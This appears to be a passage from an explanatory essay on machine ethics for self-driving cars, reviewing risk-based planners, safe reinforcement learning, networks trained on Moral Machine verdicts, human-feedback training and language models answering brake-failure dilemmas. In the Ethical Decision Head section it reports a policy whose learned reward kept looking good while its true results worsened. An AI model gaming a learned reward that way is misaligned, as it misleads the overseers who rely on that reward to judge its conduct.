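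Responsibility scores are hard to get right. Someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be running from an attacker, and Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the car can't tell which. In the formula printed in their preprint, the average term divides each risk by the number of people, but the responsibility term doesn't. With three people present, those two terms together would reward the car for increasing the risk to anyone whose responsibility score is above one third. This is probably a mistake, because they write that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

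They didn't test the term, since the other road users in their simulation followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car. EthicAR leaves the term out.

The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is another number that somebody has to choose. Governments already make similar choices without stating them as probabilities. When they set a speed limit in a town, they accept some injuries so that people can get where they are going. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that the safety of today's human drivers could give a first indication of the right value, but they expect the public to demand greater safety from a machine. They don't propose a figure.

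### Training a policy to respect the cost

To train EthicAR under its cost limit, η, Li and Okhrin combine the reward and the cost into a single score with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable price on danger:

score = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − η).

Training adjusts the policy to raise the score. It also raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

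Suppose the cost limit η is 0.6. A fast policy earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 0.9, and a careful one earns 18 at a cost of 0.6. When λ is 2, the fast policy scores 19.4 and the careful one scores 18. But the fast policy's cost exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches 10, the fast policy scores 17 and the careful one still scores 18. The car therefore learns to slow down without anyone having to decide in advance how many points to subtract for each unit of danger.

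The multiplier λ rises only after the cost exceeds the limit η, so training can overshoot and oscillate before it settles. Once the policy is well under the limit, λ can fall to zero, and further reductions in risk then bring no reward beyond the ordinary one for avoiding collisions. The choice of η therefore matters, but η is hard to interpret. It limits a weighted sum of risks, inequalities and harms over a whole drive, with later moments counting for less, so a limit of 0.6 doesn't translate into a number of injuries.

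Danger is also rare. Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero at most moments, with occasional spikes. Reinforcement learning of this kind stores past moments and trains on samples from them, so a random sample would contain very few dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin therefore used prioritised experience replay, which more often picks the moments where the network's predictions were most wrong.

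Two networks make such predictions, one for reward and one for cost. The method gives more weight to whichever error is larger. If the cost prediction is off by four times as much as the reward prediction, the cost error gets 80 per cent of the weight. A near miss that the cost network failed to predict therefore comes up repeatedly in training.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which does not consider risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and some written by hand to be dangerous. Most risks were near zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced clearly lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish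 one, while the car's own risk was similar or slightly higher.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much injury in them with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues blame errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest benefit to vulnerable road users is still a reduction in risk as calculated by the planner's own formula. When announcing the work, TUM (2023) said that tests on real roads would follow with a research vehicle named EDGAR.

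Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in six American cities and tested it on 75 scenes held out from training. They trained one version on the ethical cost and another on a selfish cost, which counts only the risk to the car. A third policy had no risk cost, though its reward still penalised collisions. The table gives the results at the strictest of the three limits they tried, with the spread after each average.

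| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Selfish cost | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical cost | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

The ethical version had a lower risk to the car than the selfish one at the two stricter limits, which fits Li and Okhrin's conclusion that a car that looks after others also protects itself. At the loosest limit, the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, 0.025 against 0.031. The ethical version had the lower risk to others at all three limits, but the gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is less than half of either spread, and 75 scenes is a small sample.

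The training method mattered as much as the cost, because a poorly trained car can fail to act on a decent moral cost. The ethical version's risk to others rose from 0.071 to 0.165 without prioritised replay, and to 0.213 without the part of the network that remembers recent moments. Both weakened policies were more dangerous to others in ethical mode than in selfish mode, which Li and Okhrin attribute to ineffective training.

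In one of the four scenes described in detail, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind, while the other policies tried to overtake. In another, the car had the right of way over a vehicle turning into its road. EthicAR let the vehicle in, and the policy with no risk cost hit it. Staying behind the cyclist looks sensible in heavy oncoming traffic, but it ranked last in Suryana and colleagues' version of the scene, which had no oncoming traffic and counted the driver's wait. EthicAR's ethical cost has no term for delay, though its reward favours speed and progress.

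These results depend on favourable conditions. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car perceives its surroundings accurately. Their risk estimates used the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists, which a real car could not know in advance. They also scored the finished policies with the same risk formula they had used in training, so the results leave out anything the formula misses, such as a very close pass.

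A revised version of the work from November 2025, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), has a result that is easier to interpret. Li and Okhrin compared policies that completed the same tasks and reported 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts with other road users across two sets of interactive scenarios, while comfort stayed within 5 per cent. They repeated the training with five random starting points, so the result is less likely to come from one lucky run. The tests still took place in a simulator.

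A team led by Yang Hai at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reports larger gains from a design modelled on human drivers. In *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that several road users at once affect a car's ethical decision in different ways. According to the university, the system first rates the risk to each person by speed, distance and predictability, so a child near the road counts as high risk. It then gives extra weight to vulnerable people, so the car may yield to a pedestrian even when the car has the right of way. Finally, it predicts how the car's actions would affect surrounding traffic, such as whether a quick lane change would make others brake.

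In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the system cut total risk by 26.3 per cent, risk to vulnerable road users by 51.7 per cent and risk to the car itself by 8.3 per cent. It also finished its driving tasks 13.9 per cent faster. HKUST doesn't name the planner it used for comparison. Driving faster usually increases risk, so an improvement in both speed and safety suggests that the new system drove better overall than that planner. It is unclear how much of the 51.7 per cent reduction comes from the extra moral weight.

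### Is this ethics or safety engineering?

An engineer could say that all of this is safety engineering described in moral terms. Forecasting collisions, estimating injuries and limiting risk are ordinary parts of making a car safe, and nobody needs a moral theory to prefer a trajectory that is safer for everybody. The EthicAR results partly support this objection. Risk to others was 0.327 lower under the ethical policy than under the policy with no risk cost, and the policy with the selfish cost achieved 0.299 of that reduction, or about nine tenths. The full title of the August 2025 version included "Moral Reasoning in Autonomous Driving", while the November title refers to risk control.

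The usual reply comes from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, which helped fund the Munich planner. According to IEAI's *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, planning a trajectory implicitly determines who faces more risk, even in ordinary driving. An engineer who minimises total risk has still chosen one path over another, whether or not anyone calls that a moral choice.

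The reply is right about the design, because safety engineering can estimate how dangerous each path is for each person but can't determine how to weigh one person's danger against another's. Much of the evidence, though, supports the objection. Most of the measured gains came from making a careless policy careful, and neither the Munich nor the Dresden group varied the three weights to see whether the car would then distribute risk differently, which would test the moral part of the cost directly.

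A deontologist would object that the cost contains too little ethics, because adding up weighted terms means that a large enough gain for some people can always outweigh a harm to another, which a duty is supposed to rule out. The maximum acceptable risk is somewhat like a duty, but the car may exceed it when no trajectory satisfies it. Rosen, Singh and Gelo instead represent moral norms as a ranked list of constraints, and they built 98 trolley-style test problems around such lists. Standard safe reinforcement learning methods, the family EthicAR belongs to, showed key limitations on these problems. The problems are dilemma puzzles rather than driving tests, so the results don't show that EthicAR would drive badly, but they do suggest that keeping a cost under a limit is a poor substitute for following a duty.

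The term "moral reasoning" also overstates what EthicAR does. Its policy has learned to keep a number low. People did the reasoning before training, when they chose the terms that make up that number and weighted them equally.

Geisslinger and colleagues offer their equal weights only as an example. They want the final values to come from a social consensus among all road users, informed by studies of people's preferences, and they leave open how much countries or individuals should be allowed to differ. Yang describes adjustable weights as an advantage because some countries prioritize protecting vulnerable road users and others prioritize traffic flow, and the right settings could let a car "drive like locals". That would make the car easier to sell abroad, but it would also give cyclists less protection in countries that prioritize traffic flow. Most people have no opinion on whether the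 inequality weight should be 0.2 or 0.4. They could more easily say which of two paths they think is better, and a network could learn from those judgments.

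## Can a network learn moral judgement from people's verdicts?

Researchers have trained some networks on people's verdicts only to predict which of two outcomes a person would choose. These networks are almost as accurate as the disagreement among people allows. The Ethical Decision Head, from Stony Brook University, uses people's comparisons to train a policy that steers the car. That policy did much worse with human feedback than without it. Its developers think this is because people's moral preferences differ from moral theory, but their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that there was a problem with the training.

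### Predicting answers to the Moral Machine

Most of the prediction work concerns the Moral Machine survey. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) describes an early deep network developed using simulated participants instead of real answers. Each simulated person had weights for features such as youth, faced thirteen random dilemmas, and usually saved the group with the higher total. The average weights roughly followed those that earlier researchers had inferred for Danish participants.

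The network predicted these choices better than an older statistical method when the weights had a lopsided distribution, because the older method assumed a bell curve. This shows that the network could recover a pattern its developers had put into the data, which is a useful check but not evidence about real people. The developers wanted to predict individual decisions, but training the network further on eight of a person's answers made no significant difference, so it still applied the morality it had learned from the group to everyone.

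In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared a neural network with simpler models that people can interpret, using 15.2 million choices people made between two groups of pedestrians.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules: don't swerve, and don't favour people crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each type of character | 71.9% |
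| Both of the above | 75.6% |
| Both, plus principles the researchers added later | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is the highest score possible, because participants gave different answers to the same dilemma and no model can match them all. A network that is right 77 per cent of the time is therefore close to the maximum. Most of its errors are on answers from people who disagreed with the majority.

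Agrawal and colleagues found the added principles by looking for dilemmas where the network and the readable model gave different predictions, then asking what the readable model was missing. They trusted the network over the raw answers because some of those answers were plainly odd. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent made the equivalent choice.

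One missing principle was that people save humans before animals, even if the humans are crossing illegally and the car has to swerve. The researchers then had to add an exception for criminals. They confirmed it in a new experiment, where participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. The network had learned this prejudice against criminals from the survey, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the network directly.

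### Inside a two-layer network

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, kept their network small to try to make its workings easier to understand. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which relates every item in its input to every other. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers.

The network's input has 46 items, one for each of 23 character types on each side of the dilemma. Each item is a list of 64 numbers: 32 represent the type of character, 16 the number of those characters and 16 the side they are on. This layout follows the researchers' hypothesis that moral judgement depends on who is affected, how many there are and which outcome they belong to. One extra item gathers information from the other 46, and a small final network turns the result into the probability that a person would prefer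 one side.

Goel and colleagues found that swapping the two groups could change the network's answer, though the order should not affect which group it favours. They solved this by running every dilemma in both orders and averaging the results. If the network gives a group a 70 per cent chance in one order and 60 per cent in the other, the final answer is 65 per cent.

The network correctly predicted 77.1 per cent of the choices in 1.7 million responses kept out of training. Agrawal and colleagues achieved about the same accuracy with an interpretable model on a different selection of the data.

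Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 dilemmas to find out what the network had learned, and measured how each character's presence changed the result, allowing for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability that the network would favour her side by 12 percentage points, and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4.

These figures are averages over many different groups, and although they rate a cat slightly above an old woman, people choose quite differently when the two are set against each other. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' work, lists a dilemma in which the car is heading for an old woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Even so, 67 per cent of participants saved the woman. An inspector who read only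 the averages would miss the rule that puts humans first when the other side has only animals.

Goel and colleagues also looked for where these biases arise in the network. The bias against criminals was almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals was mostly in the second. They think this could let developers remove a bias by altering one part of the network, without rebalancing the training data. But their measure is based on a correlation between the network's internal activity and its biased decisions, so it doesn't prove that altering that part would remove the bias.

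They came closer to a proof by searching for the neurons that weigh one group against the other. They found 45 out of 256 in part of the second layer and switched them off. The network's agreement with a simple scoring rule, which they had derived from its choices, fell from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent. Switching off a random set of the same size had almost no effect, so these neurons do contribute. However, always guessing the more common answer would give 77.7 per cent agreement, so the 45 neurons account for only about 8 per cent of the network's advantage over guessing, and the rest comes from other parts of this small network.

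### Predicting a verdict and getting it right

Goel and colleagues conclude that "moral competence does not require large pretrained models", but their experiment shows competence at prediction, which is a different skill. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, illustrate the difference with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would say it understood mathematics. Similarly, a perfect predictor of Moral Machine answers would give criminals less protection because the participants did.

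The naturalistic fallacy is the mistake of inferring what is right from facts alone. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) apply this idea to the Moral Machine in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. A designer could make the inference valid by adding a premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences, but Kim et al. reject that premise because whole societies have condoned slavery and racism. They also point out that the survey didn't ask about race. If its designers left race out to keep racial bias out of cars, they had already made an ethical choice that didn't come from the data.

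The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness, because ethics has no agreed equivalent of a mathematical proof that an answer is wrong. Three of the researchers who made the comparison, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, stress this in another paper, *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found that 52 scored the models against reference answers. They object that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to score against. Only 10 of the studies asked whether a verdict was within reasonable bounds.

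If there is no independent standard for checking moral judgements, people's verdicts may be the best evidence available. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought so, and compared the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" to the observations on which natural science depends. His view is the best defence of learning from verdicts, but it applies to considered convictions, and a quick click in an online game may not express one. Some mistakes can also be detected without an independent standard. If a network changes which of two groups it would save when the groups swap places, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, whichever group it should save.

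The same dispute arose over Delphi, a network that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 to judge everyday actions described in words. It had learned from 1.7 million examples of people's judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers called their approach descriptive, meaning that it captures facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad" without prescribing how anyone should behave. Critics replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a model that gives moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The critics are clearly right about cars, because a network that predicts whom the public would sacrifice, and then steers accordingly, does more than report public opinion.

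Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard questionnaires from moral psychology. Its answers tended to match the moral principles associated with the groups who had labelled its training data. These labellers were probably younger and better educated than the American population. Delphi's answers agreed with every statement that people's welfare counts equally and disagreed with every statement that harming someone can be acceptable for a greater good.

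Fraser and colleagues also show that ranking one action above another does not establish whether either is acceptable. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both accept that order, but the utilitarian would approve of the first action and the deontologist would condemn both. The Ethical Decision Head learns from comparisons of this kind.

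### How the Ethical Decision Head works

The Ethical Decision Head receives 40 numbers that describe the scene, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, the number of passengers, the relative speed of an obstacle and the number of pedestrians in each direction the car could take. It then chooses whether to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right. The network could also output braking and accelerating, but Mbrice and colleagues block both because the network acts only once braking can no longer prevent the crash.

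Whoever chose the list of 40 numbers decided what is morally relevant before the network starts. Kilov and colleagues found that deciding this is a large part of the task. On published moral scenarios, the six language models they tested did at least as well as ordinary people. When the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones, several of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

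During training, the policy receives a reward for each action:

total reward = 0.3 × safety reward + 0.7 × learned preference.

The safety reward comes from fixed constraints that the developers wrote. The learned preference comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons. Two people from a college population compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. Mbrice and colleagues chose people who had never studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics because they wanted ordinary moral intuition.

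The reward model gives each action a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person would prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues' readable models use the same formula, with each group's total value as its score.

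The raters never see or supply these scores. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73 per cent, so it can rank actions but can't show whether any of them is acceptable. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, training pulls the two scores together, just as it would if everyone thought the actions equally good. Combining the preferences of a large group of raters would therefore need a separate method.

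Once the reward model can score actions, reinforcement learning can use those scores to train the policy. Another network, called the critic, estimates how much reward to expect in each scenario. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat an action in similar scenarios if it earned more than that estimate, and less likely if it earned less.

The training method, proximal policy optimisation, discourages changes of more than about 20 per cent in an action's probability at each update, so that a few unusual rewards can't overturn what the policy has learned. Mbrice and colleagues trained the policy for two million decisions. Each scenario ends after a single decision. CARLA, a driving simulator, can supply the same 40 numbers, but the policy has not yet driven a car, even in simulation.

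### The results on 200 scenarios

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, trained the policy on 160 and tested it on the other 40. They compared its choices with labels from two ethical theories.

The Kantian label was "maintain course" in every scenario, so a program could ignore its input and still score 100 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues say that this condition only checked that the software worked. The label is also a doubtful reading of Kant. He prohibits using a person merely as a means, and a pedestrian whom the car hits after swerving away from others is not a means of saving them, because the swerve would have saved them even if that pedestrian had not been there. Kamm's principle permits turning the trolley for the same reason.

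The utilitarian label was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. This was "swerve left" in 100 scenarios, "maintain course" in 60 and "swerve right" in 40. The table compares the policy's results with those of some simple strategies.

| Strategy | Agreement with the utilitarian labels |
|---|---|
| Always swerve right | 20% |
| Always maintain course | 30% |
| Policy trained with human feedback | 42.5% |
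| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Policy trained without human feedback | 90.3% at its peak |
| Pick the direction with the fewest pedestrians | 100%, apart from ties |

With human feedback, the policy did worse than a car that always swerved left. It did much better without the feedback, but still worse than a very short computer program. The input already includes the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions, so the utilitarian task only requires finding the smallest of three numbers. Learning to do this 90 per cent of the time shows that the training can work, but the task is a weak test of moral ability.

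The gap between 42.5 and 90.3 per cent may not fairly measure the effect of human feedback. The 42.5 per cent is the accuracy on test scenarios after training had finished, or 17 correct answers out of 40. The 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200, so it is probably an average over some other set of decisions. Comparing a peak with a final result exaggerates the gap, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

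### Did the raters reward self-sacrifice?

Mbrice and colleagues think the policy learned what the raters valued, "human ethics as humans practice it". They report that in about half of the scenarios it departed from minimising casualties "in favor of self-sacrifice", and that the raters had responded well to this. They connect this pattern to omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than harm from inaction.

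This is partly plausible. Agrawal and colleagues also found, in millions of answers, that people penalise a choice that makes the car swerve. But in their data, the types of character on each side predicted choices much better than swerving and illegal crossing combined. These two raters would be unusual if reluctance to act overrode the number of victims in half of all scenarios.

With human feedback, the policy never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although it did swerve right. Omission bias doesn't explain this either, because a rater who disliked intervention would object to both. A rater in a country that drives on the right might dislike swerving left in particular, because it usually leads into oncoming traffic, but avoiding oncoming traffic protects the passengers instead of sacrificing them.

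The policy never swerved left, which may account for most of the result. Half of the labels were "swerve left". If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix, the policy had to get about 20 of them wrong, and it was right in 17 of the other 20. It would then have learned to minimise casualties fairly well whenever the correct answer was not to swerve left. The scenarios that showed "self-sacrifice", about half of the total, could be the ones in which the correct answer was to swerve left.

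The scoring is another problem for the self-sacrifice reading. The utilitarian label counts only pedestrians, so a car that kills its passengers to save people on the road is scored as correct. A wrong answer means that the car hit more pedestrians than it needed to, or chose differently between tied actions. It is hard to see how sacrificing the passengers could produce so many such errors. "Self-sacrifice" is also a misleading term, since the passengers who would die never volunteered.

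Mbrice and colleagues' own results are evidence for another explanation. As training continued, the score from the reward model levelled off while the true utilitarian result kept getting worse. They describe this as the reward model overfitting to "human preference noise", meaning it had learned accidental features of a small set of comparisons. Elsewhere they write that the self-sacrificing behaviour is not an artefact of model failure. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a model that has learned noise in two people's answers has not learned their moral outlook.

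Reinforcement learning can also make such a failure permanent. If the reward model scores left swerves too low early on, the policy chooses them less and less often, and then gets little training on the cases where they would earn a high reward. Mbrice and colleagues included a term that rewards variety to guard against this, but it may not have been strong enough.

Removing the human feedback doesn't settle the question, because it removes both the raters' values and the faulty reward model. A table of the raters' own choices would help, but Mbrice and colleagues don't provide one. The policy learned from the raters if they preferred other actions when a left swerve would have hit the fewest pedestrians, but not if they often preferred the left swerve.

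They could also swap left and right in every scenario, which would expose a bias towards one side. Goel and colleagues dealt with the same problem by averaging over both orders. A policy corrected this way could no longer favour right swerves simply because they are on the right.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is about two people and that a stable reward model needs more raters. The experiment does show that a policy trained on human feedback can settle into bad behaviour while its learned reward still looks good, but not that people prefer self-sacrifice to saving lives.

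### A theory or people's judgements?

Mbrice and colleagues end by asking whether human feedback is the right way to implement a particular moral theory. It isn't for the utilitarian theory in their experiment, because anyone who wants the car to hit the fewest pedestrians can write that rule directly, and the raters can only make the car deviate from it. Human feedback is more useful for a theory that nobody can write down completely.

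If the goal is to follow people's actual judgements, the 42.5 per cent figure measures the wrong thing. The right test would compare the policy's choices with the raters' verdicts on scenarios it had not trained on. Neither high nor low agreement with the utilitarian labels would show whether the policy passed that test. Developers therefore have to choose the target before they can tell whether the training succeeded.

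Kim (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes mimetic systems, which imitate people, from anchored ones, which start from an idea of what is valuable in itself. Kim prefers anchoring because people's behaviour may fall short of what is right.

A developer could train a system on the judgements of experts instead of ordinary people. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built a system that derives general principles from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Kim and colleagues call this one of the better attempts, but they doubt that it works. Ethicists disagree with one another, and their intuitions don't differ much from other people's. To show that the experts are usually right, a developer would need principles for checking them, and could have started from those principles.

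Kim and colleagues would instead let principles determine which facts matter and use observation to find those facts. In the cyclist scene, a principle might forbid the car to frighten people to save a few seconds. The car would then have to learn from cyclists how close a pass has to be to frighten them, but their responses would not determine what is right.

Moral philosophers often revise a principle when it clashes with a firm judgement about a case, or revise the judgement when the principle seems stronger. They call this method reflective equilibrium. *Limitations of Computational Morality* criticises a proposal to turn the method into computation, arguing that this requires first analysing the moral concepts involved.

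People can still use a network to help with moral judgement. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that an unreadable predictor of Moral Machine choices is of little use for designing cars, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' method makes the features behind those choices explicit. Their readable model contains a separate term for criminals. A designer who thinks a criminal record shouldn't affect how well a car protects someone can delete that term. The model would then predict people's verdicts slightly less well, as the designer would want, because it would no longer reproduce their judgements about criminals.

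## Can a car reason from stated principles or consult a language model?

Researchers in Saarbrücken and Delft have built systems that keep moral reasons explicit while a machine acts. The Saarbrücken agent learns rules such as "a person in the water is a reason for a rescue" and ranks them when they conflict. The Delft supervisor scores a car's behaviour on behalf of the people it affects. Both systems worked in small simulations, but someone else must still make the hardest choices. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, can also explain its choice in fluent English, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model chose.

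### Learning reasons from corrections

Reinforcement learning usually encodes morality in the reward by assigning numbers to outcomes. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that this tends to commit the designer to judging actions purely by their consequences, although no ethical theory is widely accepted. Her agent, which could be a robot or a self-driving car, bases its moral decisions on reasons instead. Its task is to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it may bump into people and knock them into the river. Others fall in by accident, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent rescues them in time.

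It reasons with default rules, an idea Dargasz takes from the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a fact to an obligation, which holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. The bridge needs two:

- if somebody is on the bridge, don't push them off;
- if somebody is in the water, rescue them.

The agent can learn these rules from a "moral judge", an authority such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person and continues its delivery, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent then adds that rule and applies it whenever somebody is in the water.

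Sometimes one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, so both rules apply. If the agent can get past without a collision, it must meet both obligations. If it can't, only the rule with the higher priority creates an obligation. The agent learns both the rules and their priorities from the judge's verdicts on its actions.

The obligation then has to control the agent's movements. A single move is enough to push someone, so Dargasz suggests enforcing the prohibition on pushing with a shield, a filter that removes any move that would violate the obligation. The policy then picks the best remaining move. A shield can only block moves, but a rescue takes a series of moves towards the person. The agent can learn those through reinforcement learning, in a separate part of the system.

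Dargasz reports that her prototype learned to reason soundly from feedback in simulated bridge worlds and acted on the obligations it derived. The judge that gave the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the prototype recovered rules that somebody had already written. The tests don't show whether it could learn from people who contradict one another.

One of Dargasz's examples shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the judge. An agent that ranks rescuing above not pushing may push a person off the bridge to reach someone who is drowning, and she considers this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would call it killing, but they could at least identify the exact ranking they object to and ask the judge to reverse it.

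Ranked reasons work less well when amounts matter. In the cyclist scene, a no-passing line is a reason not to cross, and the cyclist is a reason to leave a wide gap. Staying well behind satisfies both, so the car never needs the ranking and follows the bicycle indefinitely. A judge could add the passenger's delay as a reason and rank it above the line, but then a five-second delay would justify crossing just as much as a five-minute one. Dargasz discusses a related objection, that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities.

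### How long may the driver wait?

Suryana and colleagues do attach amounts to reasons. They built their supervisor on a theory called meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. The supervisor's scores for the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver stay at 1 until the car exceeds a tolerance, and then follow this formula:

score = e^(−0.2 × excess).

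The driver tolerates following the bicycle within 12 metres for 10 seconds, and the cyclist tolerates a car within 8 metres for 5 seconds. The policymaker does not tolerate any crossing of the centre line. The threshold for every score is 0.7, which corresponds to an excess of about 1.8.

The excess is measured in seconds for the driver and in metres for the policymaker. The car can therefore be 1.8 metres over the centre line before the policymaker's score triggers a new plan. A metre over the line counts exactly as much as a second of extra waiting because all the scores use the same value, 0.2.

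They tested the supervisor in one simulated overtaking scene. Without it, the car sped up and braked behind the bicycle all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the car followed the bicycle for 11 seconds, until the driver's score fell below 0.7. The planner normally gives the opposite lane such a high penalty that it treats the lane almost like an obstacle, but a trigger can temporarily lower that penalty. The new path went through the opposite lane, and the car arrived after 18 seconds.

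The scores of the cyclist and the policymaker dipped during the pass and then returned to 1. The cyclist's dip must have been deep. The printed formula has a reversed sign, but with the sign corrected to match the description, the safety part of the cyclist's score is 0.27 when the car passes at 1.5 metres and 0.26 at 1.2 metres, so the extra 30 centimetres makes almost no difference. Both values are far below 0.7, so overtaking doesn't meet the supervisor's own standard for the cyclist, just as waiting doesn't meet it for the driver.

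Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger signals that the current plan no longer suits somebody but doesn't resolve the conflict. They leave the choice between alternative paths to future work. They add that a threshold can't capture a driver's judgement of whether it is safe to pass with a vehicle approaching.

### Asking a language model whom to save

A language model can read a description of a traffic scene and reply with a driving action, and researchers have tried this in simulation and in real cars. Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, asked five models what a car should do when its brakes fail. It can swerve into a concrete barrier, which endangers its passengers, or carry on into a group of pedestrians. The scenarios varied in five ways:

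- each group had two, four or six people;
- none, half or all of them were aged 5 to 29;
- none, half or all of them were female;
- the risk of death was 20, 40 or 60 per cent for passengers and 40, 60 or 80 per cent for pedestrians;
- the pedestrians were crossing either legally or illegally.

These combine into 13,122 scenarios, and each model answered all of them in English. Mistral Large and GPT-4o Mini saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did so almost every time. Only the choices of GPT-4, the oldest of the five, varied enough for Xu and colleagues to estimate what they depended on. In the table, a positive weight means that a factor made GPT-4 more likely to save the passengers.

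| Factor | Weight for passengers | Weight for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Each person in the group | +0.53 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| All aged 5 to 29, compared with none | +2.19 | −0.60 |
| All female, compared with none | +1.16 | −0.77 |
| Risk of death, from 0 to 100% | +10.18 | −4.98 |
| Each expected death (people × risk) | +0.24 (not significant) | −0.78 |

Adding the weights to −10.12 gives a total U, and the probability of saving the passengers is 1 / (1 + e^(−U)). When each group has four people, half of them young and half female, and both groups face the middle level of risk, that probability is below 1 per cent. In the scenario most favourable to the passengers, it is either 65 or 96 per cent.

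Which of these applies depends on whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That factor has a weight of 2.66, but its direction is uncertain. One passage of the article implies that GPT-4 was more likely to hit people who obeyed the law, while another states that the models often blamed jaywalkers. The second reading is more plausible, but the published coding doesn't show which is correct.

Replacing an all-male group of passengers with an all-female one roughly triples the odds that GPT-4 saves them. The Munich planner's designers chose to leave out sex and age. A developer who let GPT-4 make the decision would build in preferences about sex and age without having chosen them.

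### Agreement with human answers

Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology has tested a growing number of language models on Moral Machine dilemmas. One earlier study covered four models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) covered 52, including several versions of the same products. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) covered 75 model configurations, with up to 10,000 scenarios each.

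He measured how much each of nine factors, such as age or whether the car swerves, changes the probability of a choice when everything else stays the same. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the people who took the original survey. The distance D between the two sets, treated as points in space, measures how far a model is from the average human answer.

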